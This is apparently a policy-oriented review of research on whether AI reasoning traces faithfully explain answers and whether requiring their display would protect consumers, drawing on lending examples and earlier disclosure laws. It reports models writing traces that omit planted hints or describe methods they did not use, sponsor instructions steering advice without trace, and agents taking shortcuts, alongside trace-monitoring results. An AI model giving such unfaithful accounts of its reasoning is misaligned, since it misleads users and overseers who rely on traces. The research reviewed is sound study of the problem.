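In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without separate checks. They set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the steps rather than on something unstated. The steps must cover every important cause of the answer, though not every calculation inside the model. The reasoning must be sound by the standards of its subject.

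Traces fail these conditions in different ways. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the next line without noting the change. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. A model may also take a shortcut that the trace leaves out. Researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found it combining something like a lookup table for rough sums with more exact calculation. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues regard this kind of omission as the mildest, because the account is partial rather than false. The planted hint is the worst case, because the trace presents a decision process the model didn't use.

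Some researchers suspect that traces can misrepresent how a model reached its answer partly because of how language models are built. A model performs many calculations at once, but a trace is a single line of text, so it can follow at most one of several routes to the answer. Better training might make traces more accurate, but not completely accurate.

A trace's length doesn't show whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares 100 traces written with and without a cue to the answer. The traces with the cue had about as many steps, so they would look equally thorough to a reader, but far fewer of those steps affected the answer. This happened even on questions where the model would have given the cued answer anyway.

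In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace", which they say imply that the model takes steps like a person's and that users can see how it works. They consider the metaphor dangerous because it misleads people about what the models are and how to use them. The objection applies directly to consumer products such as the Claude app, which has a "Thinking" section.

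We accept people's explanations even though people also invent reasons after the fact, but Barez and colleagues argue that we can cross-examine a doctor or an official against records and other evidence, whereas people often use traces without any such check. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

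The most direct reply is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They think the planted-hint test confuses leaving something out with getting it wrong, since any short account of a complicated process omits things. They applied other measures to traces that had failed the test. In one, they made the model "unlearn" a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one small Llama model, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

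In another experiment, researchers took the trace the model had written after seeing the hint and pasted it into the original question, with the hint removed. The model still became more likely to give the hinted answer, even though the trace never mentioned the hint. So these traces carried some of the hint's influence and didn't only justify an answer the model had already chosen.

They also sampled many traces for the same question. When given sixteen attempts at a question with the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint in at least one trace in close to 90 percent of cases. The other two models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. This is good evidence that a trace can omit a hint by chance, but it is little help to a consumer, who gets only one trace. The pasting experiment is also of little help to consumers.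 A trace that pushes the model toward C without naming the professor does influence the answer, but it still misinforms the reader about why the model chose C.

The first experiments used small models that were not trained specifically to reason. In a later version, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) add reasoning models and limit the claim. They say "only that the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness", not that all traces are faithful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues now cite this caution and recommend that people keep using traces for communication and monitoring.

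### Tasks that require written working

The better argument for traces applies to hard problems. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" in one step, without needing to write about it. If the hint takes several steps to decode, the model may have to use the trace as scratch paper, which makes its working visible. Anthropic acknowledged that its own questions were not difficult enough to require this.

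In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research nonprofit METR gave models math problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were plain, and others had to be worked out, such as an email about a brainteaser whose solution, plus four, gave the answer. In 21,272 runs where the model could not decode the clue without writing out its reasoning, the researchers found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

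The researchers also had OpenAI's o3 model read each trace, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model being tested had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the cases and did almost as well on easy clues that the traces often failed to acknowledge, so a trace can evidently reveal much that it does not state.

To get this result, METR used an unnatural prompt that made the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of honest solutions. If one answer in a hundred used a clue, the detector would correctly flag 99 out of 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 376. An investigator could use it as a first filter but would need more evidence to make an accusation.

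METR's standard is also looser than a consumer would want. In one of its illustrations, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace contains a false statement that the model was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful in its relaxed sense because the trace includes every step of the calculation. That would satisfy a safety team looking for suspicious calculations, but a similar trace would mislead a borrower who wanted to know where the advice came from.

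Later work supports the distinction between easy and hard tasks. In a 2026 replication on eleven models, Dhoot compared plain hints with coded ones, such as "(X + D) mod 4", which the model had to convert into numbers and back into a letter. With plain hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without saying so was 3 percentage points above chance for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With coded hints, the largest excess was 5 points. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.5's raw trace, so some of its 38 points may come from summaries that left out a mention of the hint. On multi-step arithmetic, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) reports that models had no answer ready after reading the question and worked it out as they wrote. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* had already found that models relied heavily on the trace for some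 tasks and not at all for others.

Which tasks count as hard depends on the model. In Dhoot's tests, most models needed to write out their steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A statute could not list the tasks on which traces are reliable, because the list would probably shrink as models improved, even before developers moved any reasoning out of text.

### Evidence, but not an account of causes

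Barez and colleagues ask whether a trace states what caused the answer, while METR asks whether a reader can learn something from it about what the model did. A trace can fail the first test and pass the second, and it can be reliable on one point but not on another. In the borrower's case, the model may need to write out the calculation that turns 15 percent for two weeks into 390 percent a year, so those lines probably show how it got the figure. But it doesn't need to write anything out to favor one lender over another, so a sponsor's instruction could determine that choice and leave no sign in the trace.

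How strongly a trace with no mention of a sponsor suggests that the advice was unaffected depends on the model. Suppose a sponsor's instruction sways 30 of every 100 loan recommendations and never appears in the trace when it has no effect. If it appears in 25 percent of the swayed cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, a borrower who sees no mention should still put the chance that it swayed the advice at about 24 percent. At DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of 89.9 percent, the chance falls to about 4 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because the rates come from quiz hints rather than sponsorships, but they show why a trace with no mention of a sponsor is weak evidence when the model is untested. A trace that does name the sponsor at least proves that the model processed information about the sponsor.

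A rule should not let a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal hand over a trace instead, or let a company accused of steering customers defend itself by pointing out that the trace doesn't mention steering. Investigators and users could still use what a trace does contain as a lead to check against other records.

The label matters too, because most people will believe a heading such as "Thinking" or "How I reached this answer". Anthropic advises reading the summary to check how Claude reached a conclusion, but the company's own research doesn't fully support that advice. A required label could read: "The AI wrote this text before answering. It may leave out what decided the answer."

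## Testing whether users judge answers better with a trace

A trace that leaves out some of the model's reasoning could still help someone catch a mistake. Suppose the borrower's chatbot reads "15%" on the lender's fee page and reports it as the yearly cost without checking what period the fee covers. An attentive reader of the trace might notice the missing step. But the trace would also show that the model looked up the fee and did calculations, which might make the borrower trust the answer more. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger, mostly with exam and puzzle questions.

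### How to measure false acceptance

In the most useful experiments, people see several AI answers, some right and some wrong, and say which ones they believe. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers they believe. A low rate is not enough to show that a display works, because a display that made people suspicious of everything would bring the rate close to zero but also lead them to reject right answers.

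Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can be high even when people accept answers without evaluating them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that if an AI is right 90 percent of the time, someone who accepts every answer is 90 percent accurate without reading anything. A trial should therefore report both the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong ones. A trace helps only if it widens the gap between these two rates. If it raises both by ten points, it has made people more trusting but no better at telling good answers from bad.

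Zhu and colleagues also propose a stricter score. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing any reasons. For each group, they calculate how often readers who see the reasons judge the answer correctly, then average the four rates equally. A reader who accepts every answer gets 100 percent in two groups and zero in the other two, for a score of 50 percent, no better than guessing. Reasons score well if they help readers correct their mistakes without leading them to abandon correct judgments.

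### The Arizona State experiment

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, Arizona State University, 2026) is the most direct test of raw traces. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online, in five groups of 25, and gave each person eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek's R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

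The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's raw traces, and the third saw summaries of them, written by GPT-4o mini in up to 250 words. For the fourth group, another model wrote a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The fifth group received a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
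|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and match the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different accuracy figures, including 53.8 percent for the answer alone and 56.2 percent for summaries. It also gives the acceptance rate for right answers shown with a raw trace as 76.0 percent in one place.

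According to the abstract, traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. But people who saw raw traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no trace or explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations fit the abstract's description better because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found.

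Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9 percent with one-sided explanations, 43.6 percent with summaries, 41.9 percent with raw traces and 40.9 percent with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to the groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in all five.

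One study concludes that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But raw traces gave the same accuracy as two-sided explanations, and summaries also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The results are still discouraging if traces are meant to protect consumers. People who read traces accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and their accuracy was only about ten percentage points better than a coin toss.

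### How much of the difference could be chance

Each group made about 200 judgments, which is too few to measure differences of this size. Judgments made with raw traces were 7.4 points more accurate than those made with the answer alone, or 6.6 points by the figures in the main text. The 95 percent confidence interval for the larger gap runs from about 2 points in favor of the answer alone to 17 points in favor of the trace.

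Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the judgments as independent. Someone who trusts AI tends to accept its answers, so eight judgments from one person contain less information than eight from different people. If the correlation between one person's judgments were just 0.05, 200 judgments would contain about as much information as 148 independent ones. To detect a 7.4-point gap reliably, a trial would need about 700 independent judgments per group. That would take nearly 90 people judging eight answers each, and more because each person's judgments are correlated.

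The figures for false acceptance are weaker still, because only half of the answers were wrong. The rates were 54.0 and 54.2 percent, and the interval around the difference extends about 14 points either way. Raw traces could therefore considerably reduce or increase false acceptance, and this experiment would probably have missed either effect. The rise in acceptance of right answers is better supported. The same simple calculation puts it between about 2 and 28 points, but it is one of many possible comparisons, and Palod and colleagues did not test traces directly against the bare answer.

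The researchers instead compared each group with the two-sided group. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems, seeing only the answer lowered the odds of a correct judgment by 28 percent (p = 0.032). This result is the statistical support for the claim that two-sided explanations work, but it is fragile. The regression gives a range of 0.53 to 0.97 for the odds ratio, while a direct calculation from the counts gives 0.50 to 1.11, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Allowing for differences between people normally widens such a range, but here the regression's range is narrower. In a simpler comparison in the appendix, the advantage of two-sided explanations ranges from −2.6 to 17.0 points, which also includes no effect.

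### Who benefited, and which traces people liked

Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "Might solve it with more time" | "Cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
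| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation. Palod and colleagues argue that two-sided explanations are best for people who are unsure, which is true of the middle column. In the last column, raw traces had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust, at 43.9 percent compared with 45.9 percent for two-sided explanations. This column is the most relevant to consumers, who often ask chatbots about things they can't work out themselves.

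The subgroups are small, however. The 61.5 percent in the first column could be 8 correct judgments out of 13, or 16 out of 26. Summaries seem to help people who cannot solve a problem but barely help people who might, and this difference is hard to explain and may well be noise.

Participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They found raw traces helpful in 56.5 percent of cases, summaries in 64.0 percent, two-sided explanations in 72.4 percent and one-sided explanations in 83.0 percent. The rating for one-sided explanations was the least justified, because a different model had written them afterwards without seeing how R1 reached its answers.

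People who called a trace helpful accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers they saw, while people who called it unhelpful accepted 11 of 49. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. People rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer. Still, a company that chose its display by asking users whether it was helpful could easily choose one that made mistakes more convincing.

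A trace that nobody can follow may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. About 56 percent of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45 percent of those with helpful ones.

### Two-sided explanations

A two-sided explanation gives users the reasons an answer may be right and the reasons it may be wrong, much as peer review gives an editor a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The borrower might read that the 15 percent figure matches the lender's fee page but may cover two weeks instead of a year, and that warning would be more useful than several pages of trace.

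The model may not think of it, though. In the paper's sample problem, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as a wrong sign that would have led to option B. R1 had made none of them, and a model can produce objections like these to any answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that such arguments influence people even on common-sense questions. Across 3,000 human ratings, arguments for an answer, against it, or both changed how plausible people found it.

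Two-sided explanations may work partly by making people more doubtful in general. In the Arizona State experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with raw traces, but also fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the product is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With raw traces, they would accept 27 wrong answers and reject about 238 right ones. With two-sided explanations, they would accept about 23 wrong answers and reject about 307 right ones. Rejecting 69 more right answers to avoid four mistakes could be sensible for loans but not for recipes. Users who knew that the chatbot was usually right would presumably reject fewer answers in both cases.

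A law requiring companies to show reasoning traces would not produce these explanations, because a model writes them as new text after the answer. Legislators who wanted them would have to require them separately.

### Whether people notice errors in the reasoning

Some researchers have instead tested whether people can find flaws in the reasoning itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 800 participants. Each participant saw a picture and a description of a social situation, then an AI's step-by-step argument that the behavior was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers had planted an error in some of the arguments, and participants had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

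Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of arguments with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those that skipped an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5 percent of arguments that had none, so the missing step raised reports by only about 24 percentage points. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced on their own. They are a serious problem for disclosure because, as the planted-hint tests showed, traces often mislead by leaving something out.

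Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that someone would report an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording, though they did not measurably change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. A company that reworded its traces or summaries to sound more confident could therefore make them less useful for catching mistakes.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the AI's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error. They suggest that agreement discourages scrutiny, but the figures would look the same if finding an error led people to disagree. The experiment can't show whether displaying the reasoning was better than hiding it, because every participant saw some reasoning. No one normally asks a borrower whether the text contains an error, so 39.4 percent may be optimistic for ordinary use.

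*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports the most favorable result for traces. Its 50 participants, recruited through university classes, saw the same problems in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located planted errors 95.5 percent of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of clean examples. With a direct answer, the figures were 60.0 and 12.5 percent.

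This is a large difference, but several features of the design may have exaggerated it. A direct answer has little reasoning in which to plant or find an error. Each participant also saw all six versions of a problem, some with an error and some without, so they could find the mistake by comparing versions. The 95.5 percent would correspond to 21 successes in 22 attempts. The reasoning also averaged only about four steps per problem, while a raw trace can run to thousands of words.

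Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Most chose as their favorite the format in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, but participants using it found the planted error only 57.1 percent of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of clean examples.

Other small trials point in different directions. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them with the AI's reasons. The students were correct 83.6 percent of the time with the answer alone and 80.9 percent with the reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had passed a mathematics test to take part and could evidently check many answers themselves. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust something, with and without a model's step-by-step explanation. The explanations improved accuracy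 by 28.97 percent and confidence by 24.73 percent. These totals don't separate good explanations from bad ones, so they provide little evidence about false acceptance.

Zhu and colleagues also tested many more explanations with AI judges, after finding that these agreed moderately with human judges. More accurate models did not give reasons that were easier to check, and their reasons for wrong answers were often harder to recognize as flawed. Training one small model on human preferences reduced the share of otherwise missed errors that the judges caught using its reasons, from 71.7 to 60.2 percent. The judges were helped by information from outside the original explanation, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Rewriting the reasons in a different style or adding well-calibrated expressions of doubt did not help. The study tested explanations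 in the visible response, not hidden traces, but a hidden trace also comes from the model whose answer the user is trying to check.

### Readable traces and useful traces

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people in four groups to rate different texts accompanying five questions and answers. On five-point scales, R1's raw traces scored 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, while summaries of them scored 2.87 and 2.04. People also thought the summaries had fewer missing steps, rating them 4.54 for completeness and the raw traces 3.33. Yet each summary condensed a trace into under 100 words, so it must have left out much of the detail. A smooth text can apparently seem complete because readers never see the difficult parts.

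These ratings don't measure how well people judge answers. In the later experiment by Palod and colleagues, people again liked raw traces least of the displays, but they judged answers at least as well with them as with summaries. Two of the three researchers worked on both studies, and Kambhampati had also argued publicly against treating traces as thinking, so replication by another group would be valuable.

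Better presentation makes traces easier to read but may not help people catch mistakes. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a model to divide traces into labeled phases that readers could expand. The 18 participants found this easier than raw text, which one compared to "a book without chapters", and 17 preferred one of the two visual versions. But the problems were so easy that at least 16 participants judged the answer correctly with each display, which left almost no room to detect an improvement.

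*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used a harder test, in which half of the answers were wrong. Eighty people checked solutions to four mathematical word problems, presented either as ordinary step-by-step text or as separate, labeled steps with clickable links between them. They rated the structured version more useful and easier to use. Their accuracy was 62 percent with the structured version and 68 percent with ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. The structured answers were about three times as long, which may have canceled out the benefit of the layout.

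*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people using interactive displays were better than readers of ordinary reasoning text at judging whether the reasoning was correct and at finding the step that contained an error. The most successful version presented the reasoning as an interactive graph, with playback controls and a summary of the problem. It let readers focus on the relevant steps instead of working through the whole text. The contrast with Schröppel's result suggests that structure alone is not enough, and that a rule requiring a particular layout could easily require one that doesn't work.

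The problem predates reasoning models. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people used simple statistical models to estimate apartment prices. Some saw exactly how the model weighed each feature of an apartment, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. The workings were completely accurate, so even a perfectly faithful trace might distract a user from an obviously wrong answer. In the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, whether correct or not.

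### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments took place inside a consumer product. People judged problems that researchers had chosen, usually in a single session and with at most a small bonus at stake. Someone borrowing $400 has more reason to read carefully, but may also be tired, worried and in a hurry. Over months of use, people might learn which signs in a trace predict a mistake, or they might stop reading the traces.

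The texts tested also differ from what a law would require products to show. Palod and colleagues tested real raw traces, but their summaries came from GPT-4o mini, not from the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use in their apps. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a model to condense Gemini's raw reasoning, which the researchers judged too long for participants, into three reasons written as if the AI were working them out on the spot. The finding in its title is relevant to the borrower, who knows things the chatbot does not, such as whether an employer often pays late. But that finding is about text the researchers designed to be readable.

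Other work measures how people feel about a chatbot. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested a chatbot that displayed thoughts for five seconds before replying to people's personal problems. The thoughts emphasized either emotional support or expertise. The study measured something closer to the reassurance that Weller described than to how well people judge answers.

Experiments usually put the trace on the screen, but users of the Claude app have to click to open the summary, and few people read disclosures in other fields. If one user in twenty opened the trace and became 7 points more accurate, average accuracy across all users would rise by about a third of a point. The people who read traces may also be unusual. Eight of the nine participants in a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had recruited them because they were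 experienced users.

The most important thing these studies leave out is checking the answer elsewhere. Palod and colleagues chose difficult problems and tried to create a setting where people could not verify the answer independently. Schröppel excluded 36 of 122 recruits for repeatedly copying text from the questions or answers, a rule meant to prevent the use of outside tools. Both decisions make sense in an experiment about explanations. But the best thing the borrower could do is open the lender's fee page, and a trace could either prompt that check or make it seem unnecessary. A trace that slightly improved people's unaided judgment could still leave them worse off if it stopped them from looking things up.

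A company could measure this by randomly assigning users to see a raw trace, a summary or neither, then comparing how often each group opened a source and how often it accepted wrong answers. Outside researchers could run the same trial with open-weight models.

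## Learning from earlier disclosure laws

In experiments, researchers show people the trace and ask what they think of it, but a law would have to work without a researcher present. Legislators have long used disclosure mandates, which are legal duties to give people information, in areas such as lending, medical consent, online privacy and hiring. Many of these laws disappointed because people didn't read the information, or because companies with something to hide found ways to comply without revealing it.

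### Why people skip disclosures

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the most sweeping case against disclosure laws. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* reviews evidence from consumer lending, patients' consent to treatment, contracts and constitutional rights, and concludes that mandates fail to inform people or improve their decisions. It partly blames the politics behind the laws and the incentives of the companies that have to disclose. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) adds that disclosure "cannot be fixed" and can do more harm than good.

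In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then work out what kind would help. If a chatbot steers a borrower toward a sponsored payday loan, that might mean restricting sponsored loan advice instead of adding a disclosure about it.

Other scholars disagreed in The Regulatory Review. One doubted that the failures justified dismissing every mandate. Another accused the professors of ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. A third agreed that disclosure usually fails but called it a "fig leaf" for a society that hasn't regulated its markets properly. On that view, a trace requirement could do harm simply by letting legislators say they had dealt with chatbot advice.

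The clearest evidence of how few people read disclosures comes from software licenses. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

Far too few shoppers read the terms for this "informed minority" to protect everyone else. In a 2009 version of the study, Bakos and colleagues found that offering one better term, maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every informed shopper. They thought this would probably remain true with ten to a hundred times as many readers, or up to about one shopper in five. They acknowledged that sellers might still behave well to protect their reputations.

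Making reasoning traces easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. On this evidence, a law requiring the Claude app to open its "Thinking" section automatically might add few readers.

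Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free software, which suggests that suspicion prompts people to read. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will open the trace when an answer looks odd, but the borrower's "15 percent" doesn't look odd.

### How long it would take to read the traces

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, by McDonald and Cranor, estimated how long Americans would spend reading the privacy policies of the websites they visited, as privacy law seemed to expect them to. The median policy on popular websites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

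People took about six minutes to search a policy for a single fact. At that rate, even skimming would take 154 hours a year.

The same method, applied to traces, multiplies the number of words in a trace by the number of questions a person asks in a day, then divides by 250. The table assumes ten questions a day. Its text lengths are also assumptions, chosen to fit the range OpenAI gives developers, which runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word.

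| Text | Assumed length | Reading time per question | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 150 words | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Short raw trace | 300 words | 1 minute 12 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Medium raw trace | 1,500 words | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Long raw trace | 15,000 words | 1 hour | 10 hours |

Reading medium traces would take 365 hours a year, about one and a half times McDonald and Cranor's figure for privacy policies. The true figure could well be higher, because raw traces contain backtracking and corrections, and 250 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed, too fast for checking someone's reasoning. Users also need to read a privacy policy only once until the company changes it, whereas every question produces a new trace.

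Nobody needs to read every trace. Reading one medium trace a week, at six minutes each, would take about five hours a year, and six minutes is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a $400 loan. The time needed to read traces counts against a law that relies on people reading them routinely, but much less against one that lets people ask for a trace when they want it. The borrower would still have to know which answer to check, and could open the lender's fee page in less than six minutes.

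Software could do some of the reading. Privacy advocates tried this with P3P, a standard format that let a browser compare a site's policy with the user's preferences. McDonald and Cranor note that popular browsers supported it but most users remained unfamiliar with it. A tool that searched traces for sponsors' names would be easier to build today, but companies would have to provide the traces in a form it could read.

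### How many users open a trace

The public evidence on whether users read reasoning traces is mostly remarks by company staff. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in 2025 that very few Gemini app users read them. In spring 2026, a member of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave a similar reason for hiding its thinking by default. Posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, he wrote that "most people don't look at it" and that the product responded faster when it didn't have to produce summaries. Users could turn the summaries back on in a settings file.

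He gave no figure either, but the claim fits what researchers have found for licenses. It is particularly striking for Claude Code because its users are mostly programmers, who have more use for a trace than most people do.

Some of those programmers objected. One wrote that they often stopped Claude when they saw it thinking in the wrong direction. Another said that reading the reasoning often made them realize they had left an instruction out of their request. A third used scripts to interrupt the agent whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared in its reasoning, because in their experience it meant the agent was about to take a shortcut. Others were less impressed by the reasoning, including one who had often watched Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" and then do the right thing anyway.

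A legislator who wanted better evidence could ask the companies what share of users ever open a trace, what share of answers they open one for, and how long they keep it open.

### Making true information hard to read

Companies also influence how many people read a disclosure, since they usually decide what it looks like. It is difficult to prove that a company has made a document complicated on purpose, because some subjects really are complicated. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) avoided this problem by using a laboratory game in which complexity had no purpose except to confuse.

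In each round, one player (the sender) saw a secret number from 1 to 10, and another (the receiver) had to guess it. Receivers earned more for a closer guess, while senders earned more for a higher guess, whatever the number was. Senders could not lie, but they could choose to have the computer report the secret number as a sum of up to twenty numbers. A secret 3 might appear as "3" or as "7, −4, 9, −10, 1". Receivers had a minute to answer.

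In theory, every sender should end up reporting plainly. A sender with a 10 gains by showing it. Receivers should then assume that anyone who sends a long list has a number below 10, which gives a sender with a 9 a reason to report plainly too. The same reasoning continues down the scale to a sender with a 1, who has nothing to gain from clarity.

The 294 participants behaved differently. More than 72 percent of senders used five numbers or fewer when the secret number was 9 or 10, and more than 72 percent used at least fifteen when it was 1 or 2. The tactic worked, because receivers guessed too high by an average of 1.2 when the secret number was 1 and 0.9 when it was 2. The median guess was still correct, which suggests that senders benefited from a minority of guesses that were far too high.

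Receivers seem to have known that a long list was a bad sign, but trusted their own arithmetic when they had one in front of them. When the researchers asked afterwards, participants estimated that the secret number behind the longest reports had averaged 2.5. It had actually averaged 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. About a third of them overestimated how well they had done on a separate math test.

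Receivers made fewer errors as they played 30 rounds and learned the right answer after each one, but senders still profited. Jin and colleagues contrast this with similar experiments in which senders could stay silent and repeated feedback taught receivers to treat silence as bad news. Chatbot users might likewise learn to distrust a product that shows no reasoning but fail to distrust one that shows far too much.

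Adding up numbers isn't the same as reading a model's reasoning, and the game gave senders a stronger motive to mislead than many companies have. But every report in the experiment was true, so it does show that requiring disclosures to be true is not enough.

Disclosers can also gain by being vague. In a voluntary disclosure experiment in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders could report a range that contained the true value instead of the value itself. They profited from doing so at the expense of receivers who didn't ask why the message was vague.

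### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit of the tool every year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results can be. It relies on applicants and others who see the figures to put pressure on employers.

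*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on 155 students who searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Some of the notices were in website footers, FAQs or downloadable files, among diversity statements and privacy notices that looked much the same. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

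The law's main weakness is its definition of a covered tool. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore use the same software and disagree about whether they had to publish anything. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

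The researchers could not tell whether an employer with no audit on its website was breaking the law, had decided that its tool was exempt, or did not use such a tool. They call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published audits were suspiciously favorable. Only nine of the 386 ratios they reported were under 0.8, the level below which US regulators generally suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

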